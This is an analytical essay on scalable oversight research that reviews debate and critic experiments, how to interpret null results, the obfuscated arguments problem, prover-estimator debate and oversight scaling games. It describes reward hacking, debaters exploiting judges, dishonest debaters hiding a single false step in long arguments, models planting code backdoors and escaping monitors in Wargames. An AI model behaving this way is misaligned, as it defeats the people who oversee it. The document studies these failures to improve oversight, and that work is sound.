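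Debate did not help the AI judges in the study. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent under consultancy (p = 0.041) and by a similar amount under debate, with no significant difference between the two final scores. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent after debate. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind them. Their human result fits this poorly, because people were presumably the furthest behind and still gained. People and small models differ in more than ability, however, and Kenton and colleagues had already raised the possibility that judging debates is unfamiliar work for models trained to answer questions directly. Funders should therefore be cautious about using AI judges as cheap substitutes for people, since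 results with one do not predict results with the other.

### From better verdicts to better training

None of the three 2026 studies trained a model on the judge's verdicts. They therefore give only indirect evidence that a protocol improves training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Carro and colleagues single it out as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. The baseline was standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where another model's ratings replace people's. For a company deciding whether to try debate in training, this result deserves more weight than any of the gains in judge accuracy, because the study measured the behaviour of the trained model. In the study by Wells and colleagues,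 debaters learned to exploit their judge, which is a reason to replicate this result before relying on it.

These experiments give very little support to the claim about models whose answers no expert can check. Bowman and colleagues say that a method should succeed on the first attempt across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. Even that, they say, would only suggest that the techniques are likely to work on superhuman systems in some important ways. Their experiment covered two question sets, and the later studies have not attempted anything close to this standard.

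## Whether a null result means a bad idea or a bad test

When an experiment finds no reliable difference between a protocol and its baseline, the cause may be an idea failure or an implementation failure. In an idea failure, the protocol's central claim is false, so better execution would not make it work. In an implementation failure, the researchers ran the test poorly or used people or models that weren't capable enough for it. A funder should stop paying for work on the protocol after an idea failure, but might reasonably pay for a better test after an implementation failure.

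### The Duhem-Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. Every prediction also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The logician Willard Van Orman Quine extended the point to the rest of our knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

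Suppose researchers predict that a critic will make judges more accurate. The idea is that people can recognise an error once someone points it out. But the prediction also assumes that the critic finds real errors and that the judges read what it writes. If accuracy doesn't rise, either the idea or at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

Most oversight experiments depend on six such assumptions, and researchers can check each of them.

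| Assumption | Check | Sign of a bad test |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better at the task than the judges | Measure both alone, and the judges with ordinary tools such as web search | Judges do as well without the model |
| The judges are able and motivated | Positive control: give some judges help that ought to work | Even good help makes no difference |
| The AI's assistance is useful | Ask experts to rate it, or replace it with an idealised assistant | Experts rate it poorly, or judges improve only with the idealised version |
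| The judges have enough time | Dose-response test: vary the time limit | Accuracy is still rising at the longest limit |
| The models are good enough at their roles | Dose-response test: compare prompted models with trained ones | The benefit grows with training |
| The sample is large enough | Calculate a confidence interval for the gain | The interval includes gains that would matter |

A positive control is a condition in which the effect should appear. For example, a chemist who tests water for lead also tests a sample she has added lead to. If that sample comes out negative, the test is faulty. A dose-response test varies the amount of something, such as time or training, to see whether the experiment used too little of it.

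The idealised assistant is probably the most informative check. Researchers replace the AI's help with the best help an expert can write. If judges still don't improve, a better model is unlikely to make the protocol work, at least with those judges. If they do improve, the AI's poor help explains at least part of the null result. Researchers still wouldn't know whether any model would give help that good, especially one trained to win an argument.

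### Two written debates that did not help

In 2022, a group based mainly at New York University published two null results on debate with human judges. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long, and the writer could choose up to three short excerpts as evidence. Whenever a judge picked their answer, the writers earned a bonus, which was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

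The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' criteria for being tempting. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0 per cent when judges saw only the story, 73.3 per cent when they also saw the excerpts, and 71.7 per cent when they saw the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.

The excerpts worked as a positive control. They raised accuracy, so the judges could use help and the experiment could detect it. Lack of time is not a convincing explanation for the null result. Accuracy hardly changed across pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and extra time helped most when judges had only the story. The judges also seem to have paid attention, since their median score was 88.9 per cent on easy questions included as a check.

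Parrish and colleagues suggested another explanation. Debate may depend on each side exposing the flaws in the other's case, and neither side did so in their study because each argument stood alone. They said the study was not strong evidence against the wider usefulness of debate, and left a test with more rounds to future research.

They ran that test later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers produced replies to the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half and gave them five minutes per judgment. When the payment scheme made it worth answering at 60 per cent confidence, judges chose correctly on 74.8 per cent of questions without arguments and 72.2 per cent after both rounds. When the scheme encouraged them to abstain unless they were at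 least 75 per cent sure, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 per cent. Neither the arguments nor the replies had a statistically significant effect.

The researchers also rated the quality of a sample of arguments and replies from the debates, which averaged more than 7 out of 10. They judged that 90 per cent of the replies on the correct side, and 85 per cent of those on the incorrect side, clearly answered the other argument. Bad writing and missing rebuttals are therefore unlikely to explain the second null result. The small number of judges might explain it. There were only 16, and the study reports a significance test on their accuracy but no confidence interval to show how large a benefit it could have missed.

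Both null results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The judges who saw no arguments still had the excerpts, although choosing evidence is normally part of a debater's job. The comparison measures only what arguments add to evidence that someone has already selected. If the excerpts count as part of the debate, the baseline should be the story alone, and the one-turn version did nearly 4 points better than that on the questions above.

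### What changed before debate succeeded

By the time Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues reported gains on the same dataset, at least four things had changed:

- The judges could no longer read the story.
- The baseline was a consultant arguing for an assigned answer, where the earlier baseline had been the story with excerpts.
- The debaters argued against each other directly, whereas the writers in 2022 had replied to arguments left over from an earlier study.
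- Some of the debaters were language models.

Any of these changes, or some combination, could have produced the gains, so the later successes do not show what went wrong in 2022. Other results do make some explanations more likely than others.

The number of debate rounds is unlikely to explain a null result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained one model for single-turn debates and found that the judge was as accurate as with two-turn debates. The judge was also only slightly more accurate with debate than with two separate arguments without rebuttals, at 82.5 against 82.2 per cent on easier questions and 65.7 against 62.0 per cent on harder ones. However, the judge was a language model, and people may respond differently.

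The debaters' skill probably matters more than hiding the story from the judges. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were 84 per cent accurate when people debated and 74 per cent accurate when a person acted as consultant (p = 0.04). With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent. The story was hidden in both cases, so hiding it was not enough to produce a detectable gain from debate. The researchers partly blamed weak debaters. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35 per cent of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3 per cent for people.

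If that explanation is right, better AI debaters should help judges more, which is what Khan and colleagues later found. But the trend may not continue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports persuasion experiments in which true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person. It suggests that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. The persuaders faced no opponent, though, so the experiments don't show whether a good rebuttal would restore the advantage.

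The hidden story and the new baseline are also plausible causes. A direct test would take fairly little work, because Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments from their one-turn study. Another team could show these to new judges, with and without the story, and compare each group with judges who see no arguments. If the arguments helped only when the story was hidden, access to evidence would be the likely reason.

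The gains reported since 2022 come from tests of whether judges who can't look things up do better when they hear two opposing advocates instead of one. Those gains do not overturn the earlier null results, which remain evidence against the claim that written arguments help people who can consult the source themselves.

### A precise null from a weak intervention

Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right on 36 of the 48, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI tools. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The control group therefore had open consultancy plus web search, a stricter baseline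 than in most debate studies.

The researchers chose a sample large enough to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points, or four more correct answers out of 48. The group with research questions scored 73 per cent and the control group 74 per cent (p = 0.19). The standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied, were 6 and 4 points. If each group had 53 people, the uncertainty in the difference is:

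standard error = √(6² ÷ 53 + 4² ÷ 53) ≈ 1.0 point

95% confidence interval ≈ −1 ± 2 points, or −3 to +1

The result therefore counts strongly against an 8-point gain, and even a 2-point gain would fit the data poorly. The upper end of the interval equals about half a question out of 48. The experiment was also more precise than planned, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of a little over 3 points at these standard deviations. After the experiment, the interval is a better guide than the planned power because it shows which effects are still plausible. But it accounts only for differences between people, so it does not show what would happen with 48 different questions.

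Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment, described in the extended version of their paper, that gave a much less informative null result. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. They scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 69 per cent. The researchers had chosen the sample size for a different comparison, between assisted people and the model alone. Their published intervals imply that reading both arguments could have changed accuracy by between −2 and +10 points. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). Someone who counted this experiment as a second null of equal weight would be far too pessimistic about one-turn debate.

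The main experiment had an adequate sample but inadequate assistance. The researchers asked experts to rate GPT-4's research questions for the 12 problems it had got wrong. On average, the experts thought only 39 per cent of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55 per cent of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants who followed the list conscientiously could easily spend most of their 20 minutes on questions that didn't matter.

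The capability gap was doubtful too. The team recruited ten more people who used web search without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they averaged 73 per cent, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. People could therefore find most of the answers online, and GPT-4's advice gave them no clear advantage over searching by themselves. Ten people outside the randomised experiment are weak evidence, but a larger group like this would be a valuable addition to any oversight study.

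Another possible problem is that many participants said they became more confident in GPT-4's answer when their research found nothing to contradict it. Average confidence in its answers rose after the research in both groups, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Other protocols could have the same problem if judges know the model's answer in advance, although the researchers caution that the bias may be weaker with better protocols or expert judges.

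The null result therefore shows that these research questions, given to people like these, did not noticeably improve their answers. It should hardly change anyone's belief about the wider agenda, because research questions this poor would probably have failed whether or not people can use good ones. The researchers agree, writing that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested only simple protocols on two-option questions, and did not test multi-turn debate.

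The result would have been more useful if experts had written the research questions, standing in for an idealised assistant. A null result would then have been evidence against guided research in general. The experts would have had to write questions for all 48 problems, because better advice on only the 12 that GPT-4 got wrong would have revealed which ones those were.

GPT-4's poor research questions may or may not have been an implementation failure, depending on what the idea was. If the idea is that guided research helps people judge an answer, the questions were just a bad example of guidance. But if the idea is that a model can direct people to the flaws in its own answers, the poor questions are evidence against it, because a model that has missed an error may also miss the question that would expose it. Researchers need to decide which claim they are testing before they see the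 results.

### The first wave and the second

Recchia and colleagues recruited participants in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with research questions scored lower than the control group, at 72 per cent against 74 per cent (p = 0.027). Among the 39 in the second, those with research questions scored 75 per cent and the control group scored 74 per cent (p = 0.54).

The researchers were dissatisfied with the first wave's instructions and incentives, so they changed both. People in the first wave earned a flat rate per question, and if they finished early they had to spend the remaining time checking GPT-4's claims. People in the second wave received a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could stop once they were sure. They could also take longer than 20 minutes, though few did.

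We can't tell whether the extra pay repaired a bad test, because several things changed at once and the researchers did not assign people to the two waves at random. The difference between the waves could also be due to chance, even though the result was significant in only one of them. Based on the published figures, the difference is about 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1 to +7.

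Other evidence counts against low pay as the main explanation. In the second wave, people still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. In the preliminary experiment, offering a £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. It is therefore safest to rely on the combined result, and anyone who suspects that pay matters should randomise it in a new experiment.

### When to stop accepting excuses

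The Duhem-Quine problem also makes bad ideas hard to reject, because people can always blame a null result on the test. Sometimes they are right, but someone who accepts every such excuse will never abandon an idea.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested a way to tell good excuses from bad ones. He thought scientists may reasonably protect the core of a research programme by revising the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if those revisions lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

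Astronomy provides examples of both. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier attributed the difference to an unseen planet and calculated its position. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the second planet, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

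By this standard, debate has a mixed record:

- Parrish and colleagues explained their first null by the lack of rebuttals. This predicted that replies would help, and in their next experiment they didn't.
- Michael and colleagues blamed weak AI debaters, which predicted that stronger ones would help. Khan and colleagues found that they did.
- After the second null, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might still work on highly technical tasks. Elasky and colleagues did find gains on programming problems, but these came from the critic's opening statement and not from the rebuttals.

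This record justifies more work on critics and on better debaters. It gives much less support to the claim that the back-and-forth exchange is what helps judges.

Preregistration makes after-the-fact excuses easier to spot. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Recchia and colleagues did this and listed their departures from the plan, including the change in pay and the ten people who worked without AI. Readers can therefore tell that the comparison between waves was exploratory. But a plan for detecting a gain does not usually specify what anyone should conclude if there isn't one. For that, researchers and funders need to agree on a stopping rule, which should state:

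- the claim that counts as the idea;
- the smallest gain over open consultancy that would justify more work;
- the checks a test must pass before a null counts against the idea;
- how many repairs the team may try, and what each should achieve;
- what happens to the funding if they fail.

Suppose a team studying guided research decides that a gain of less than 4 points isn't worth pursuing. It first tests research questions written by experts. If the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is below 4 points even with those, the team stops, since a model is unlikely to do much better than the experts. If the experts' questions help but the model's don't, the team gets two attempts to improve the model's questions. Under this rule, the null result from Recchia and colleagues would have used up one attempt. The project would have continued, because nobody had tested questions written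 by experts.

A strict rule can also end work on a sound idea, since nobody foresees every fault in an experiment. The rule should therefore determine funding without requiring anyone to conclude that the idea is false. It should also state when the project may reopen, for instance when experts rate at least 80 per cent of a new model's research questions as useful. "When models are better" is too vague, because supporters could say that after every failure.

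## The obfuscated arguments problem, a failure found in the idea itself

The clearest case in oversight research of an idea itself failing came from debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. The researchers found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater then can't refute the argument, even when both debaters know its conclusion is false.

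### Physics debates at OpenAI

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they had run only small proof-of-concept experiments and built a web page where people could try it. The following year, a team at OpenAI that included Irving, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano began testing it with people in every role. In the set-up that *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes, two people who understood a question well stood in for highly capable models. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one using any tactic that worked. The judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

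The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

The team first planned a conventional experiment, in which they would have many crowdworkers judge each debate and compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. They dropped this plan after finding that debates still failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. They decided that the honest side needed a clear and systematic advantage, and set a target of more than 90 per cent correct verdicts. They then mostly debated among themselves, and whenever the honest side lost, they looked for the reason and changed the rules to remove it.

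| Dishonest tactic or problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and each round continues with one disputed claim until the judge has only a narrow point to decide |
| Using a vague phrase in one sense and later in another | Cross-examination: the opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
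| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The debate can turn to which answer the claims support |
| Returning to the same question indefinitely | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of a debater's score |
| Claiming 99.99 per cent certainty when 98 per cent is right, which wins 98 per cent of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

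A debate about an iceberg with air inside it shows why the team needed cross-examination. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. Displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but if it means the ice and the air together, displacement stays the same and nothing overflows. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked. A copy of the debater would not know which attack was coming, so it would have to choose one meaning. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

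### A mistake that nobody can find

These rules left one problem unsolved. Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that the distances would be equal without friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

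In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through so many steps that a simple search would probably miss the few wrong ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their example from formal logic shows how to construct one. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. They choose a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false as far as either debater can tell, and then argue:

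1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is wrong, but the second is true, because logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first part is false. If A is true, the second step is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one step is therefore wrong, and the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge.

The dishonest debater then similarly splits the challenged step into two. If that step was true, both new ones are true, and if it was wrong, exactly one of them is wrong. After ten rounds, the full argument would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater has guessed ten times, so the judge has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up at the mistake.

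The judge can't reject every argument of this length, because a sound argument may also need 1,024 steps. A dishonest debater facing the sound argument would say that one of the steps must be wrong without being able to say which, and so would an honest debater facing the flawed one. Checking a few steps hardly helps either. A judge who checks 20 at random will find no mistake in the sound argument, and will find none in the flawed one with a probability of about 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, which would raise a belief of 0.5 that the argument is sound to only about 0.505.

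Judges might learn to distrust arguments that look as artificial as this one. The physics debates were more worrying, because the team could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for all its questions and found no easy way to tell them from honest ones. The honest arguments were long too. Two had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

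### Why better judges and more money do not remove the problem

A more accurate judge helps little, because the step that reaches the judge is nearly always correct. More checks help only if they cover most of the argument. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the mistake among 1,024 steps, the judge would have to check 973 of them. The dishonest debater could respond with ten more rounds, which would take only 20 more statements and produce an argument of over a million steps. Barnes and Christiano also point out that anyone who can check every step doesn't need debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes.

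More capable debaters may not help either. Experts often know an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years. To convince a layperson, they have to replace these with a long chain of simple steps, and their expertise may not help them find a mistake in such a chain. A model could have the same difficulty. If both debaters are copies of one model, an improvement that helps the honest copy find mistakes will also help the dishonest copy hide them.

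The result counts as an idea failure because the debaters understood the questions, the judges were capable and had enough time, and the team had repaired the other faults it found. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie still failed. The mathematical result behind that claim assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class of problems called MA, where someone can write out the whole argument and have it checked. They expected iterated amplification to have the same limitation, since a model could split a question into subquestions that it can't answer.

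Irving and others had raised the general worry several years earlier. The experiments then showed that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language, but not how common the problem would be in practice. Barnes said at the time that the team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In 2025 she thought it plausible that her method would not work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The finding therefore refutes a general claim about debate, but debate might still work on many important questions.

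### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave the first theoretical reply. In its approach, one AI system writes out its reasoning in full, the other looks for a wrong step, and a person judges only a small part of the reasoning. In the example above, the honest debater could go through all 1,024 steps and point to the mistake.

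"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant, so if a model drafted a legal contract, a person would have to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

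The guarantee assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. It also requires reasoning that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, the model would have to document how and why every part works. This requirement avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the main attraction of the original proposal, that debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large to write out.

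### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims but no longer expect the honest side to find the mistake. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last round. Rewards in earlier rounds depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of an error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the error's size.

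Take an argument with ten steps, one of them wrong, where neither system knows which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a step and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. Its average reward is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 0.9 is too high also gives an average of zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the mistake. If the prover knew that all ten steps were true, it would gain 0.1 every time.

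The researchers prove two general results:

- **Soundness.** For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward low if it often gives wrong answers.
- **Completeness.** An honest prover earns a positive average reward against any estimator, as long as it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies favour the drug holds until 50 of those 200, a quarter, turn out to be wrong. A proof with 300 essential steps fails if even one of them is wrong. The researchers measure this with a number, ρ, which is 4 for the studies and 300 for the proof:

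probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest error in a subclaim's probability

The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, which is its value for a chain of ten essential steps. Training on such small rewards would take many debates.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the prover loses, just as it would with a false answer. That outcome is safe, but it makes the protocol much less useful for questions that depend on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

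The guarantees also concern only average rewards, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular question. The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires the true answers, so nobody could use that method in training. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The researchers corrected the error in a revision dated July 2026.

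In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many true answers. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed with her overall assessment, and the summary says that nobody yet knows whether most questions have stable arguments.

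### An early test with small models

Guan and Hou describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* (2026) as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used small models, starting with Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY, and larger models in place of the human judge. For up to 100 rounds, they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to expose its errors. The models did not become more truthful, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour.

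Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that model size isn't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't establish this. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability, which suggests that the model was too weak for its role. They also trained the estimator only for accuracy, whereas in the protocol it gains whatever the prover loses. The experiment was probably an inadequate test of the idea by the previous section's standards for null results. It does point to a real gap in the theory, since a proof that honest play is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

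### What the finding changed

Barnes and Christiano did not recommend abandoning debate, but they thought theory and machine-learning experiments were now better ways to investigate the problem than more debates between people. The two protocols followed, and theorists are still working on the question. For example, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover instead of two competing ones. Experimental work also continued, including a debate project at Anthropic that a researcher described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023).

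Later experiments mostly could not have detected the problem. Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2025 that they had been "too underpowered in various ways". Sample size is only part of the reason. A debate with two short turns about a story leaves little room for an argument with hundreds of steps, so running more such debates would not reveal the problem either.

Barnes argued for experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question, and for asking whether they reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment designed to show a statistically significant gain over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The OpenAI team had to explain the judges' remaining errors because its target was 90 per cent accuracy, whereas a rise from 60 to 75 per cent would have counted as a success under the other design without any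 such explanation.

A funder who wants to find faults in an idea should therefore pay people to study failed debates closely and let them change the rules as they learn. A small sample is enough for this work, because one well-understood counterexample can refute a general claim. Finding out how often the fault occurs requires a larger sample, preferably of questions that leave room for long arguments. The OpenAI team studied failed debates closely but didn't measure how often the fault occurs, so funders still have no good estimate of how many useful questions it affects.

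## Whether tests on today's models can rule an agenda in or out

The OpenAI team found obfuscated arguments in debates between people, so their finding did not depend on how capable models were in 2019. Most other oversight experiments, though, depend on the models available at the time. Researchers want the agendas to work on later models whose answers no expert can check, so anyone who drops or adopts an agenda because of a current experiment is making a prediction about those models.

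### The argument for ruling out

A funder who wants to drop an agenda after a null result might reason as follows:

1. Today's models are easier to supervise than future ones.
2. The protocol failed a fair test on today's models.
3. A protocol that fails in an easy case will also fail in a harder one.
4. The protocol will therefore fail on future models.

The checks for telling a bad idea from a bad test can show whether the test was fair. But the premises about easy and hard cases could be false even if the experiment was flawless.

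In some ways, today's models clearly are easier to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. But most protocols also give the supervisor AI help, and today's help is weaker too. Take a model that designs bridges, a critic that looks for flaws, and a judge who rejects a design only after the critic points out a flaw and the judge understands it:

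share of flawed designs rejected = share in which the critic finds the flaw × share of those flaws the judge understands

If the critic finds the flaw in 30 per cent of flawed designs and the judge understands 80 per cent of the flaws it finds, the judge rejects 24 per cent of the flawed designs. A critic that found 90 per cent would raise this to 72 per cent. But the designs will also become more sophisticated, so a better critic might still find only 30 per cent of the flaws. Supervision with this protocol gets harder only if the difficulty of finding flaws grows faster than critics' ability to find them.

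Some protocols may not help until the models reach a certain level of capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) assumes that skill at an oversight task stays flat up to some minimum level of general ability, then rises steadily and finally levels off. The paper illustrates the first flat part with a toddler, who loses every game of chess. A slightly older toddler would also lose every game, so an experiment that gave toddlers chess lessons would find no benefit, however good the lessons were. Debate may have had such a threshold, which would explain why it began to help once the AI debaters improved.

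The reply that a failed protocol will work with better models could excuse any failure, so a funder should ask for evidence before accepting it. Good signs are that the protocol's results improve across a range of increasingly capable models, or that it works when human experts take the AI's role. Without either, there is little reason to expect better models to make the protocol work.

The premise about easy and hard cases has a different weakness. In an easy case, the baseline may already be so accurate that a protocol can add little. A calculator won't make an accountant more accurate at 7 × 8, but it will at 7,143 × 8,962. Similarly, a critic might not help with programs that the judge can check alone, but might help with longer ones. The premise is more convincing when judges perform poorly in absolute terms. If judges with good AI help still approve a third of the flawed programs they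 see, they probably won't do better on harder programs with the same help.

### Failures that better models would not fix

Some failures come from the human judge. If the judge in the bridge example could understand only 10 per cent of the flaws the critic explained, the judge would reject only 10 per cent of flawed designs even with a perfect critic. Researchers can detect such a limit today by giving judges help written by experts.

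A limit in human judgment counts against every protocol that relies on the same judges to do the same task, but it counts against the whole agenda only if no reasonable variant avoids it. Companies can choose better judges, train them and redesign what they see, although Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for the hardest research questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to misjudge.

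The objection that today's assistants are too weak also doesn't apply to a proof of impossibility, as long as the proof covers more capable ones. If a proof shows that no debater with realistic computing power can win honestly under certain rules, a better model won't help. But the proof applies only under those rules. Theorists changed the rules of debate in response to obfuscated arguments, and a funder could reasonably have switched from funding research on the old rules to funding research on new ones.

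Experiments on today's models can rule out particular protocols, and occasionally a whole agenda. Anyone arguing for dropping an agenda should identify the cause of the failure and explain why more capable models would not remove it.

### The argument for ruling in

After a positive result, an enthusiast might argue:

1. The protocol worked at the tested gap between supervisor and model.
2. The trend will continue as the gap grows.
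3. The model will behave the same way when experts cannot check its answers.
4. The protocol will therefore work on future models.

A good sandwiching experiment can establish that the protocol worked at the tested gap. The other premises concern conditions outside the experiment.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability of both sides. They treated it as a game between a supervisor, the Guard, and a system that tries to defeat supervision, the Houdini. They used up to 14 language models and had each play both roles in four games:

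- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two debaters, who count as the Houdini, and chooses an answer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

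The researchers gave each model one rating as Guard and another as Houdini in every game, using the Elo system from chess:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 64 per cent of games if it is 100 points ahead and 9 per cent if it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model scored 400 points higher than the supervisor in general ability. The estimates allow for supervision in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90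 per cent chance each would give only a 73 per cent chance overall.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Success with random play |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost none |

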